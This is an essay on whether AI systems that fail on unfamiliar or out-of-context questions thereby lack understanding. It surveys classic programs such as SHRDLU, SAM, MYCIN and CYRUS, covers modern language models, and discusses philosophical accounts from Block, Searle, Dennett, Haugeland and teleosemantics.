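# Whether Language-Using Systems That Fail on Out-of-Context Questions Lack Understanding

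## The systems in question and the kinds of question they fail

Computer programs have answered questions in ordinary language since the 1960s, and people have argued for nearly as long about whether any of them understand it. Much of that argument is about cases where a program answers many questions well and then fails on one that looks far easier, and observers conclude that it had not understood the others either.

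OpenAI's ChatGPT can browse the web, write code and analyse images, but it can get the time wrong. When a journalist at the technology site The Verge asked for the time at 11:08 in the morning, ChatGPT answered that it was 12:42 PM in New York, "assuming your system clock is correct", according to the extract in Briefly's *Why can't ChatGPT tell time?* Users may also get the right time or a polite refusal, sometimes within minutes of a wrong answer, according to Slashdot's summary of the same article, *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?* Someone might infer from these errors that ChatGPT doesn't understand the word "time", even though it can write an essay on the history of clocks.

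In this debate, understanding is a grasp of what words mean or of how the parts of a subject relate, though accounts differ on what that grasp consists in. The argument from failure is the inference from a system's failures on unfamiliar questions to its lack of understanding. Its strength depends on why the system failed, and the reasons differ between programs whose knowledge people wrote by hand and programs that learn from text.

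### Programs written by hand

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed about toy blocks on a simulated table. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) held that a program must have some grasp of the subject under discussion to handle language sensibly. He contrasted SHRDLU with ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's own words. ELIZA might answer "What time is it?" with "Why do you want to know what time it is?" Winograd observed that a program can produce such a reply without much understanding.

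SHRDLU had more to work with: a grammar, a dictionary that defined each word in a form the program could execute, a record of every object's size, shape, colour and position, and rules for deducing facts about the blocks and planning moves. When Winograd typed "pick up a big red block", the program analysed the sentence, found a red block in its record with a green one on top of it, moved the green one aside and lifted the red one. It also stored its past moves and the goals they served, so it could answer repeated "why did you do that?" questions by naming each goal in turn, ending with "because you asked me to".

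Winograd's sample dialogue also shows the limits of this knowledge. SHRDLU answered that a block can support a pyramid because the scene contained an example, but with no example of a pyramid supporting another pyramid, it could not say whether that was possible. When Winograd told it to stack up two pyramids, the simulated robot tried and failed.

Users could add words to SHRDLU's vocabulary. When it rejected "steeple" as unknown, Winograd defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then built one. In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a user offering SHRDLU a squirtgun for a big red block, an exchange reproduced in The Universe of Discourse's blog post *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026). SHRDLU replies that it does not know the word "trade". The user explains that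 a trade is a free exchange of property, but then "free" has to be defined using "act", and "act" using "people". "Steeple" had worked because its definition used only words already in the dictionary, all of them about things on the table, whereas defining "trade" immediately requires words about things beyond the table. Haugeland concluded that SHRDLU did so well only because its domain contained nothing that could require real understanding.

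At Yale, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson chose subjects closer to daily life. They proposed the script, a stored sequence of the actions people expect in a familiar situation such as a restaurant meal. The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used a restaurant script to answer questions about short stories. Lehnert's *What Makes Sam Run?* (1975) gives an example in which John goes to a restaurant, the hostess seats him and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating, but SAM can report that John ate lobster because the script puts eating between ordering and leaving.

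When asked "Did the waiter give John a menu?", SAM first matches the question against the script, in which the customer always receives a menu but the person who hands it over can vary. Lehnert's rule treats the variable part as the point of the question, so SAM looks up who gave John the menu in this story, finds the hostess, and prints "No, the hostess gave John a menu."

SAM answers many why-questions using a small hierarchy of goals. Eating is at the top. The middle level contains going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and the bottom level contains minor acts such as getting a menu. SAM explains a minor act by citing the next goal in the level above. For example, it answers that the hostess gave John a menu so he could order. It explains ordering by citing the top goal, eating.

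The procedure cannot answer a slightly different question, "Why did John order a hamburger?" Ordering something is fixed and the dish varies, so the rule picks out the hamburger as the point of the question. But the hierarchy, which records what ordering is for, has no information about tastes, prices, habits or anything else that might explain why a person prefers one dish to another. Lehnert classed this question with "Why did John walk to the restaurant?" as one that needs data from outside the script, and wrote that little could be said about such questions until the group had developed that data.

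The programs could handle surprising events if the programmers had foreseen them. Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh show SAM processing a story in which the hamburger arrives burnt, and answering that John did not pay because he was angry and left. It is harder to explain a story in which the waiter drops the hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway. Lehnert suggested that John must not have known, but finding that explanation requires working out what John did and did not see, a kind of problem she described as far from resolved. In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could put in a script for every possible story, and looked to more general planning mechanisms to cover the rest. Some in the field still held that programs of this sort literally understood their stories, and John Searle directed his Chinese Room argument against that claim in 1980.

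MYCIN, a medical program from the same decade, failed in a way that was harder to notice. It advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. As McCarthy (1984) describes in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the program asked about symptoms, suspected organisms and laboratory results, and the doctor typed single words or standard phrases. Its knowledge consisted of rules, each with a pattern and an action. When a pattern matched the facts so far, the program carried out the action, which might be another question or a recommendation. Used as its designers intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists.

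McCarthy observed that MYCIN could have information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because cholera kills through diarrhoea, which needs treatment first. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise their own limits. SHRDLU at least printed a message when it was given an unknown word. In the cholera case every word was in MYCIN's vocabulary and the recommendation looked like any other, so only a reader who already knew about cholera would see that anything was missing.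 McCarthy added that the physician presumably would know.

Researchers working on SHRDLU and similar projects hoped to make their "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then join them up. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus argue that this could not work. They distinguish a universe, a set of interrelated facts, from a world, an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives people's activities their sense. The business world and the theatre world are local elaborations of the one everyday world that people share. The Dreyfuses argue that nobody can assemble the everyday world from such pieces, because every piece presupposes it. The restaurant script, for example, includes paying, but paying makes sense only to someone with some notion of property, debt and what happens to customers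 who walk out, and none of that is specific to restaurants.

They also doubted that the missing background consists of facts. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may simply become skilled at recognising typical cases and responding to them. There would then be no underlying theory of everyday physics for a programmer to write down.

This criticism persuasively explains why SHRDLU and SAM could go no further, and Winograd came to accept much of it. But it targets knowledge represented as explicit symbols and rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought neural networks, which learn from examples, were worth pursuing again, so applying their criticism to today's systems requires further argument.

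### Language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers don't write in a script for situations such as a restaurant visit. The network is a mathematical function with billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*).

Training begins with an enormous body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which might become "str", "aw" and "berry". For each position in the text, the model takes the preceding tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, it reduces the sum, over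 all positions t, of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Some models instead learn to fill in a hidden word in mid-sentence. The network acquired whatever it holds about restaurants or blocks because doing so improved its predictions.

After this stage, a network continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and, for mathematics and programming, on whether a checker accepts the result.

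In use, the model receives a prompt made up of the user's question, the conversation so far, and any instructions or documents that the operating company adds. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. The weights normally stay fixed, so an answer can draw only on the weights and the prompt. A surrounding program often decides what goes into that prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness; it builds the prompts, processes the answers and calls outside tools such as a web browser. The harness can change the answer to the clock question. OpenAI can give ChatGPT access to a system clock, and a model that gave the wrong time without one may then give the right time with the same weights.

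The Universe of Discourse describes its writer's February 2026 conversation with Claude, Anthropic's language model, in which he asked Claude to pretend it had a blocks world and then put Haugeland's offer to it. Claude first refused to set a large block on a pyramid because the pointed top would not hold it, whereas SHRDLU would have had to try the move. Offered a squirtgun for a big red block, Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirtgun but could add a red block if the user wanted one. The user then proposed to designate the squirtgun as Claude's property, and Claude agreed to the trade with a joke about threatening uncooperative pyramids. The Universe of Discourse takes this to show that Claude includes a model of trading and property, "or at least of how we talk about such things". The distinction between modelling these things and modelling how people talk about them is a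 good part of the dispute.

This is a single conversation, and Claude may have seen the original exchange in training, since Haugeland's book had been in print for forty years and people have discussed SHRDLU at length online. Anyone could check whether a question fell outside SHRDLU's or SAM's knowledge by reading the system's dictionary or script. A language model has no such list. Its training text may include much of the public internet, developers seldom publish the full contents, and even a complete copy would contain billions or trillions of words.

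Searching the training data for an exact question doesn't show whether the question lies outside a model's training. The sum of two particular twelve-digit numbers has probably never appeared in print, but many additions of that kind have. Whether a question is new in the relevant sense depends on the training distribution, which is the range and relative frequency of the kinds of examples a system was trained on, and people can disagree about what makes two examples the same kind. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, Melanie Mitchell gives the example "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", where a reader has to work out what "it" refers to. A model could get this right without having seen the sentence and without working anything out, because text about sports cars often mentions speed. So the claim that a question lies outside a model's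 training is usually a conjecture that needs its own evidence.

### Five kinds of out-of-context input

Out-of-context input here means a question whose right answer depends on something the system was not built for or trained on. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

1. The question may belong to another subject domain. Haugeland's squirtgun is an example, and so is the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished and to which the program replied "unrecognized response".

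2. It may concern present facts and surroundings, as "What time is it?" does. Fortune (2023) described Microsoft's new Bing chatbot as apparently confused about what year it was. More text from the past does not help here, because the answer keeps changing.

3. It may turn on how things look or feel. In March 2025 the University of Edinburgh (2025) announced a study in which leading models of the time could not reliably read the hands of a clock from a picture. For feeling, Mitchell and Krakauer offer the word "tickle", which a model can use although it has never had the sensation.

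4. It may change the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic 35 + 46 is 81. If the digits are in base nine it is 82, and a system that has met base ten almost everywhere may answer 81 regardless.

5. It may describe an ordinary situation with a requirement that nobody states, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to get there too.

These failures bear on understanding in different ways. Yervant Kulbashian, a robotics specialist interviewed by The Verge, compared a language model to a castaway on an island with plenty of books and no watch. The castaway may understand clocks perfectly well but lack the information he needs to tell the time. It would be stranger if he announced that it was 12:42. The car wash question, by contrast, contains everything a person would need to answer it, so a wrong answer is harder to attribute to missing information.

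Two technical terms sound similar to "out-of-context input" but mean something else. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. "What time is it?" fits into any context window but is still out-of-context input. "Out-of-context reasoning" is the use of facts that a model learned in training and that the prompt does not contain. Suppose a model was trained on one document that gives a novelist's birthplace as Graz and another that places Graz in Austria. If the model names Austria as the novelist's country of birth with neither document in the prompt, it has succeeded at out-of-context reasoning by using facts from its training text.

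### Failure as evidence and denial in principle

People who deny that language models understand often cite failures like these, but they do so in two different arguments. One treats failure as evidence against understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the failing system to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor had good reason to think the student understood arithmetic, and now has reason to suspect memorised answers. Mitchell and Krakauer report that AI researchers long reasoned about their systems this way, taking unpredictable errors as a key sign that the systems lacked understanding. If a later system passes the tests that an earlier one failed, as Claude did with the squirtgun, the case against the later system weakens, at least until someone shows that it passed by a shortcut.

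The other argument is that these systems cannot understand even in principle, for reasons such as the nature of programs or the limits of what text alone can teach. Mitchell and Krakauer quote an essay's claim that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if training went on "until the heat death of the universe". They also cite a 2022 survey of researchers in natural-language processing on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51 per cent agreed that one could and 49 per cent did not.

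Hubert Dreyfus argued on philosophical grounds that explicit rules could not capture the everyday background, and so he predicted that programs built from such rules would run into trouble. Their failures therefore counted in favour of his view. Searle makes no such prediction. In his thought experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets it out, the room's answers are correct by stipulation, but Searle still denies that running the program produces any understanding of Chinese.

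## What understanding and intentionality are

Whether either argument succeeds depends on what the system supposedly lacks, and MYCIN's cholera case distinguishes three things it might lack. Someone who grasps the sentence "cholera kills through diarrhoea" understands some English, and if they also believe it for good reason, they know a fact. Understanding cholera itself requires seeing how infection, fluid loss and treatment depend on one another, well enough to work out what happens to a patient who gets antibiotics but no fluids. A doctor who speaks only Bengali can understand cholera without understanding the sentence, and a pupil can memorise the fact for an exam without being able to use it.

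*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reviews what philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists mean by "understanding". Philosophers commonly begin with the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect, which people can do better or worse. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, explains this "seeing" as an ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, for instance of explanations or of what depends on what. But knowledge ordinarily requires belief, and researchers disagree about whether current AI systems believe anything.

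Chen and colleagues frame the question as "Does S understand T?" and ask anyone raising it to specify both the system S and the target T. S might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with a tool such as a clock, or the model together with the person prompting it. The choice of system matters because a model may be unable to tell the time alone but able to with a clock. The target matters as much, because a castaway without a watch may not know the time but still understand hours and minutes.

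### Abilities, internal models and histories

Chen and colleagues compare accounts of understanding by imagining two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances for certain times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For example, it gives 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 metres for two. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent, because the formula leaves out air friction.

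An ability-based account identifies understanding with what a system can do. One precedent is Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use, so that understanding "bottle" amounts to using it appropriately in different contexts. If the test score is the ability that counts, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But researchers usually treat a score as a sample of a more general ability, and they often add questions unlike the training examples. If they ask about one and a half seconds, which is not in the table, EQUATION returns 11.0 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. An ability-based account that gives enough weight to new cases therefore ranks EQUATION higher, despite its lower score.

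On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as a representation of how the target's parts depend on one another. EQUATION also ranks higher on this account, even if the two systems give identical answers, because it contains the relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains only some instances of it. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding similarly, as a movement towards compressed causal models, from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. One difficulty for this account is that a system can contain a correct model without using it correctly. Most people would hesitate to say that someone understood gravitation if his brain encoded Newton's law but he commonly misapplied it.

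On an ability-based account, an out-of-context failure can show a lot about whether a system understands, because failing where an ability should apply is part of what lacking it means. The failure counts only against understanding of the subject being tested. If EQUATION gets a falling feather badly wrong, it lacks an understanding of how things fall through air, but it may still understand how they fall in a vacuum. A single mistake also proves little, since people don't exercise their abilities perfectly. On a model-based account, the same failure is only indirect evidence, because a good internal model may have received too little information, or another part of the system may have interfered with it. A pattern of failures is more informative. For example, a system that answers perfectly for ten particular times and gives no answer for any time between them almost certainly contains a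 table.

Some philosophers also require a system to have the right kind of history. An image classifier may put a picture in "class 949", a label with no obvious meaning. The training images in that class showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. That is a reason to say that the classifier's label concerns strawberries. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another woman, Alex B., would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state if it had dealt with her, but it never has. Anyone who says that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. must appeal to history, because its abilities and internal model fit both women equally well.

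This requirement doesn't decide between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, its history connects it to actual falling objects, including the effects of air friction, though what it understands may be very narrow. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history. An out-of-context failure shows almost nothing about whether a system meets the requirement, since a wrong answer today cannot change what caused the system's states. However, failure does indirectly point to a defective history when developers repeatedly train models on model-written text, because the models lose their connection to the original data and their performance breaks down irreversibly.

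Others hold that understanding requires conscious experience, at least for some targets. Chen and colleagues quote Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother is talking about the girl's lack of experience, not her vocabulary. This requirement gives no ready way to rank LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and an out-of-context failure is evidence about whether a system meets it only if experience affects the system's answers.

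Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness. Where it does, he thinks it needs only the kind in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once, which a machine could have without feeling anything. He also notes that people who deny that AI can really think often infer that it will do badly on cases it hasn't seen. Inferring this from a lack of experience requires a premise connecting experience with performance. Turner's example doesn't supply one, because the daughter might write an excellent essay about love.

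### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table for all conversation. He was attacking the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Because a program as simple as ELIZA can fool a judge, Block removed the judge and considered a stronger claim, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason. Chen and colleagues apply his example to understanding.

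People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block supposes that a large and clever team lists every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It does nothing else. Applied to understanding, the argument runs:

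1. If the capacity for sensible conversation were enough for understanding, anything with that capacity would understand.
2. A lookup machine could have that capacity.
3. A lookup machine would understand nothing.
4. So the capacity for sensible conversation is not enough for understanding.

The obvious objection to premise 2 is size. Block took up an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation such a machine could manage. Spoken English carries about 5 bits of information per word at about 200 words a minute, or roughly 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.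 The longest test a machine of radius r can handle is

t = log₂(αr³) / β

where α measures how densely the machine stores bits and β is the 17 bits a second. Shieber allowed one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which grossly overestimates what matter can store. A machine the size of the universe would still last only 37 seconds. The limit drops to 27 seconds if signals from the machine's outer parts must arrive before the test ends, and to under six for a machine a mile in radius that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre.

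Block replied to the size objection that he needs only a logically possible machine. If someone defines intelligence as a capacity, one imaginable counterexample refutes the definition, even if the machine is physically impossible. This reply defends premise 2 well, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that good conversation is strong evidence of understanding. The strength of that evidence depends on which systems could actually be producing the conversation, and a lookup machine couldn't be. In a short article for AI researchers, Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test doesn't logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still reveal whether the extra conditions for intelligence hold.

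In support of premise 3, Block points out that if the machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own intelligence. Block nevertheless attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its elementary processing rather than to the borrowing, and would still call it unintelligent if it had come into existence through a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He thinks intelligence requires some "richness" of processing but admits he cannot say much about what this is.

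When Block presented an earlier version of the paper in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested an amendment under which a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the task gets longer. Block pointed out that this already makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

Language models memorise some training text word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and their capacity to memorise is limited (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Because they are not lookup machines, Block's example doesn't show that they lack understanding, though it does show that fluent conversation would not by itself prove that they have it.

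On Block's view, an out-of-context failure shows little unless it reveals how the system works. He considers asking a machine with year-old tapes about the latest events in the Middle East, a question much like "What time is it?" Block sets aside the machine's failure to answer because an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know about those events either. He also doesn't count the machine's flawless replies to everything else in its favour.

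### Original and derived intentionality

A different complaint about machines is that their words are not about anything. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought or sentence can be about Paris. Despite its name, it has no special connection with intending to do things.

The lines on a street map of Paris stand for streets because people drew them and read them that way, so the map's intentionality is derived. A traveller's thought seems to be about Paris without anyone having to interpret it, and philosophers call its intentionality original. MYCIN's recommendations had at least derived intentionality, because its programmers and the doctors who read them used "tetracycline" as the name of a drug. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have original intentionality. Even original intentionality would not be enough for understanding a subject, since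 a patient can think about cholera and understand almost nothing about it.

Dennett doubts that the distinction is fundamental. He describes an *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to protect its queen. In Dennett's view, if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

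On this view, a single out-of-context failure shows little, because the observer can attribute a false belief or a gap in knowledge to the system, as when someone says that ChatGPT thinks it is 12:42. Widespread inconsistency is more serious, because no single set of beliefs then predicts the answers. Millière and Buckner report a similar objection that language models' answers vary so much between prompts that the models may lack stable belief-like states.

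In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon that depends on the causal powers of brains, much as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of plants. Something made of other materials might also have intentionality if its causal powers were equal to the brain's. He used the Chinese Room to argue that running a program does not confer such powers.

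On Searle's view, failing an out-of-context question doesn't show whether a system understands. Intentionality depends on a system's causal powers, so a program that answered every question correctly would still have none of its own, while a confused person would have it even after answering every question wrongly. The view's weakness is that Searle doesn't say which causal powers matter, so nobody can examine a machine to find out whether it has them.

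### How a state can be mistaken

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, philosophers who wanted to explain intentionality as part of the natural world, approached it through the possibility of error. The simplest natural account is that an internal state is about whatever causes it. On this account no state could ever be wrong, as Millière and Buckner illustrate with a frog. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's nervous system, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake.

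Teleological accounts solve this by appealing to function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that stops still has that function. The frog's state may likewise have the function of responding to flies. Dretske emphasised what a state indicates: a state represents flies if it came to control behaviour, through learning, because it indicated flies. Millikan emphasised how other parts of the animal use the state, and asked what had to be true of the world for that use to succeed often enough for selection to preserve it. On both accounts, the state can occur when no fly is present and still be about flies.

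So a state can be mistaken only if it has content. Someone who cites a system's mistakes to show that its states are about nothing may therefore be assuming what they deny. Still, ChatGPT's wrong answer about the time doesn't show that it has original intentionality. "It is 12:42 PM" is false by the standards of English, and would be just as false if someone had picked the words by rolling dice. A mistaken state inside the model would require original intentionality, but we can't tell from the printed sentence alone whether the model has such a state.

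Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for such a state. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to distinguish singular from plural subjects. If the probe classifies the subject of the faulty sentence as plural, they shift the activity towards "singular" and leave the rest unchanged. If the model then writes the correct verb, the error probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject. This conclusion still depends on a theory of the state's function, because without one the experiment shows only that the state causes plural verbs.

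Grammatical number is a feature of text, and philosophers disagree about whether training on text can give a model's states the function of representing anything outside text. Training a model to predict the next token seems to select states in the wrong way to give them this function. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human preferences can do so, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers.

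On a teleological account, an out-of-context failure is not evidence against aboutness, and if the failure is a misrepresentation, it is evidence for it. But unfamiliar inputs can also show how little a history of selection tells us about what a state represents. If nearly every small dark moving thing near a frog's ancestors was a fly, that history doesn't obviously determine whether the frog's state is about flies or about small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet is mistaken in the first case but not in the second.

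### Caring whether one is right

Haugeland, who invented SHRDLU's squirtgun conversation, had already argued in 1979 that machines lacked something more basic than vocabulary. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) quotes his summary: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Haugeland's essay includes the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Readers need everyday knowledge about wet coats to see what "it" refers to. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT gets this right, and that current models also appear to meet Haugeland's tests for following a whole situation, as readers do when the clues in a detective story are scattered.

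Haugeland thought that passing these tests would not be enough. He held that only a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts through time, can care about guilt or self-respect, and that only such a being can read. Lemelin connects this caring with truth through the example of a biologist who studies cell division. She can't draw the boundaries between things wherever she likes, because she has to attend to her observations and the standards of her discipline. Getting things right matters to her goals and to how she sees herself. Caring in this sense is a way of existing, so a bored biologist has it too. Lemelin also rejects the idea that engineers could add it as one more component to a system that otherwise works as before.

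On this view, an out-of-context failure shows little or nothing, because people who care about the truth still get things wrong and a system with nothing at stake can be right. A model trained to say that it has no clock would only look more careful than ChatGPT, whose announcement that it was 12:42 may look like indifference to the truth. Haugeland's requirement is most plausible for texts about guilt or folly, because a reader with no stake in anything might well miss their point. But he applied it to every text that has meaning in the ordinary sense. That presumably includes a table of how far stones fall, and it is much harder to see what caring about one's own life would add to understanding the table.

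## The argument from failure, premise by premise

Where failure does count as evidence about understanding, its weight depends on the argument someone builds on it. MYCIN recommended an antibiotic for cholera and nothing else, which looks like a good reason to doubt that it understood cholera. Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the robustness strategy. In outline, it runs:

1. If a system has some capacity, it should succeed reliably at every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
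2. The system fails at a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

A failure counts most against understanding when someone can explain the system's earlier successes without it. Someone might credit MYCIN with understanding because understanding would explain its good recommendations. But its advice on cholera suggests that the program was only matching patterns in laboratory results, which would also explain the good recommendations. If nobody can explain a system's successes without understanding, it may be more reasonable to look for something that went wrong on the occasion when it failed.

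People often draw a stronger conclusion. In *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*, the cognitive scientist Marcus discusses image generators that draw elephants when the user wants a picture without any, and concludes flatly that such systems don't deeply understand their inputs. He treats the elephants as one of a long series of cases, so his argument need not rest on a single picture. But a reader could easily turn it into a deduction: anything that understands will succeed at every such task, this system failed at one, so it does not understand.

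The argument is valid, but its first premise is false as stated. An accountant who adds up a column wrongly at the end of a long day still understands addition. If one mistake showed a lack of understanding, nobody would understand anything.

A defender could say that the premise covers only tasks that need nothing except the capacity in question. That makes the premise hard to deny but also hard to use, because almost no test question requires only one capacity. To answer "What is 35 + 46?" a person has to read the digits, recognise that the questioner wants a sum, remember a carried ten and write the result. A wrong answer could come from any of these steps. Before deducing that the capacity is missing, the tester would have to rule out every other source of error.

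According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, held that a machine that did well in his conversation game could think. He also did not conclude that a machine that did badly could not think, and he recognised that an intelligent machine might play the game badly. Block similarly points out that if intelligence is defined as a disposition to pass the test, a tester can still ask whether a machine that failed really lacked the disposition, and whether one that passed did so by accident.

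### The argument at its strongest

The version of the argument that only lowers confidence can still lower it a great deal. In *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, Dennett (2004) explains why Turing expected a short typed conversation to reveal anything about thought in general. He says Turing relied on the "quick-probe assumption", the assumption that nothing could do well in an unrestricted conversation without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

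Dennett explains this with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. A city that has all these things on an ordinary day will almost certainly have a great deal else, though the dumplings themselves don't make it great. The test stops working if a small town hires some musicians and a cook and rents a Rembrandt just to pass. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), sent to an AI mailing list, reports Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted Turing test is strong enough if people use it well, and that weakened versions of it are everywhere.

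Demonstrations of conversational programs are often weak tests, because visitors ask the kinds of questions the designers had in mind. Dennett described what happened when he asked other kinds of questions of CYRUS, a program Janet Kolodner wrote at Yale. CYRUS stored events from the career of Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State, and answered questions as if it were Vance. Vance suited the project because he was often in the news but did relatively few kinds of things.

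CYRUS did more than look up stored sentences. When asked when it had last been in Egypt, it inferred that the visit would have been a diplomatic trip, searched its records of such trips, and gave a date in December 1978. It had no list of the people Vance's wife had met. When asked whether she had ever met Mrs Begin, the wife of Israel's prime minister, it inferred that the two would have met on a social occasion with a political purpose, and found a state dinner in Israel in January 1980.

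Dennett asked CYRUS whether it had ever met a female head of state, to see whether the program knew that Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher were women. It answered neither yes nor no, although it could answer many related questions correctly. Dennett concluded that it is very hard to judge a system's total competence from the performance one happens to see, and hard not to overestimate it.

This is about as strong as evidence from a single failure gets. The question had the same format and subject as the ones CYRUS could answer, and was no longer or more complicated, so there is no obvious excuse. Its successes can also be explained without assuming that it understood, since anyone could read the program and see how it turned questions into searches for a few types of event. CYRUS may have lacked only the fact that Thatcher was a woman, much as the castaway without a watch lacks the time.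 But a diplomat who has met Thatcher could hardly lack this fact. If CYRUS did, then meeting someone was connected to far less in its records than it is in a person's memory.

The quick-probe assumption amounts to the claim that a system without general intelligence will almost certainly fail. This makes passing informative, but failure is strong evidence that a system lacks understanding only if a system with understanding would also be very likely to pass. Vance himself would surely have answered Dennett's question, so both claims are plausible in that case.

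For a long time, unrestricted questions quickly exposed programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that around the end of the twentieth century, not very subtle questions easily exposed every entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's proposal, as a program. Dennett thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass Turing's test. However, van Duijn and colleagues report that current language models can. Models that converse this well have also miscounted the letters in a short word. Either a good conversation predicts less about a system's other abilities than Dennett assumed, or some failures have causes that leave understanding intact.

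Researchers have asked language models questions much like those Dennett asked CYRUS. In one false-belief test, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is away, and the child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then changed the stories slightly. They still required the model to work out a false belief, but it did much worse.

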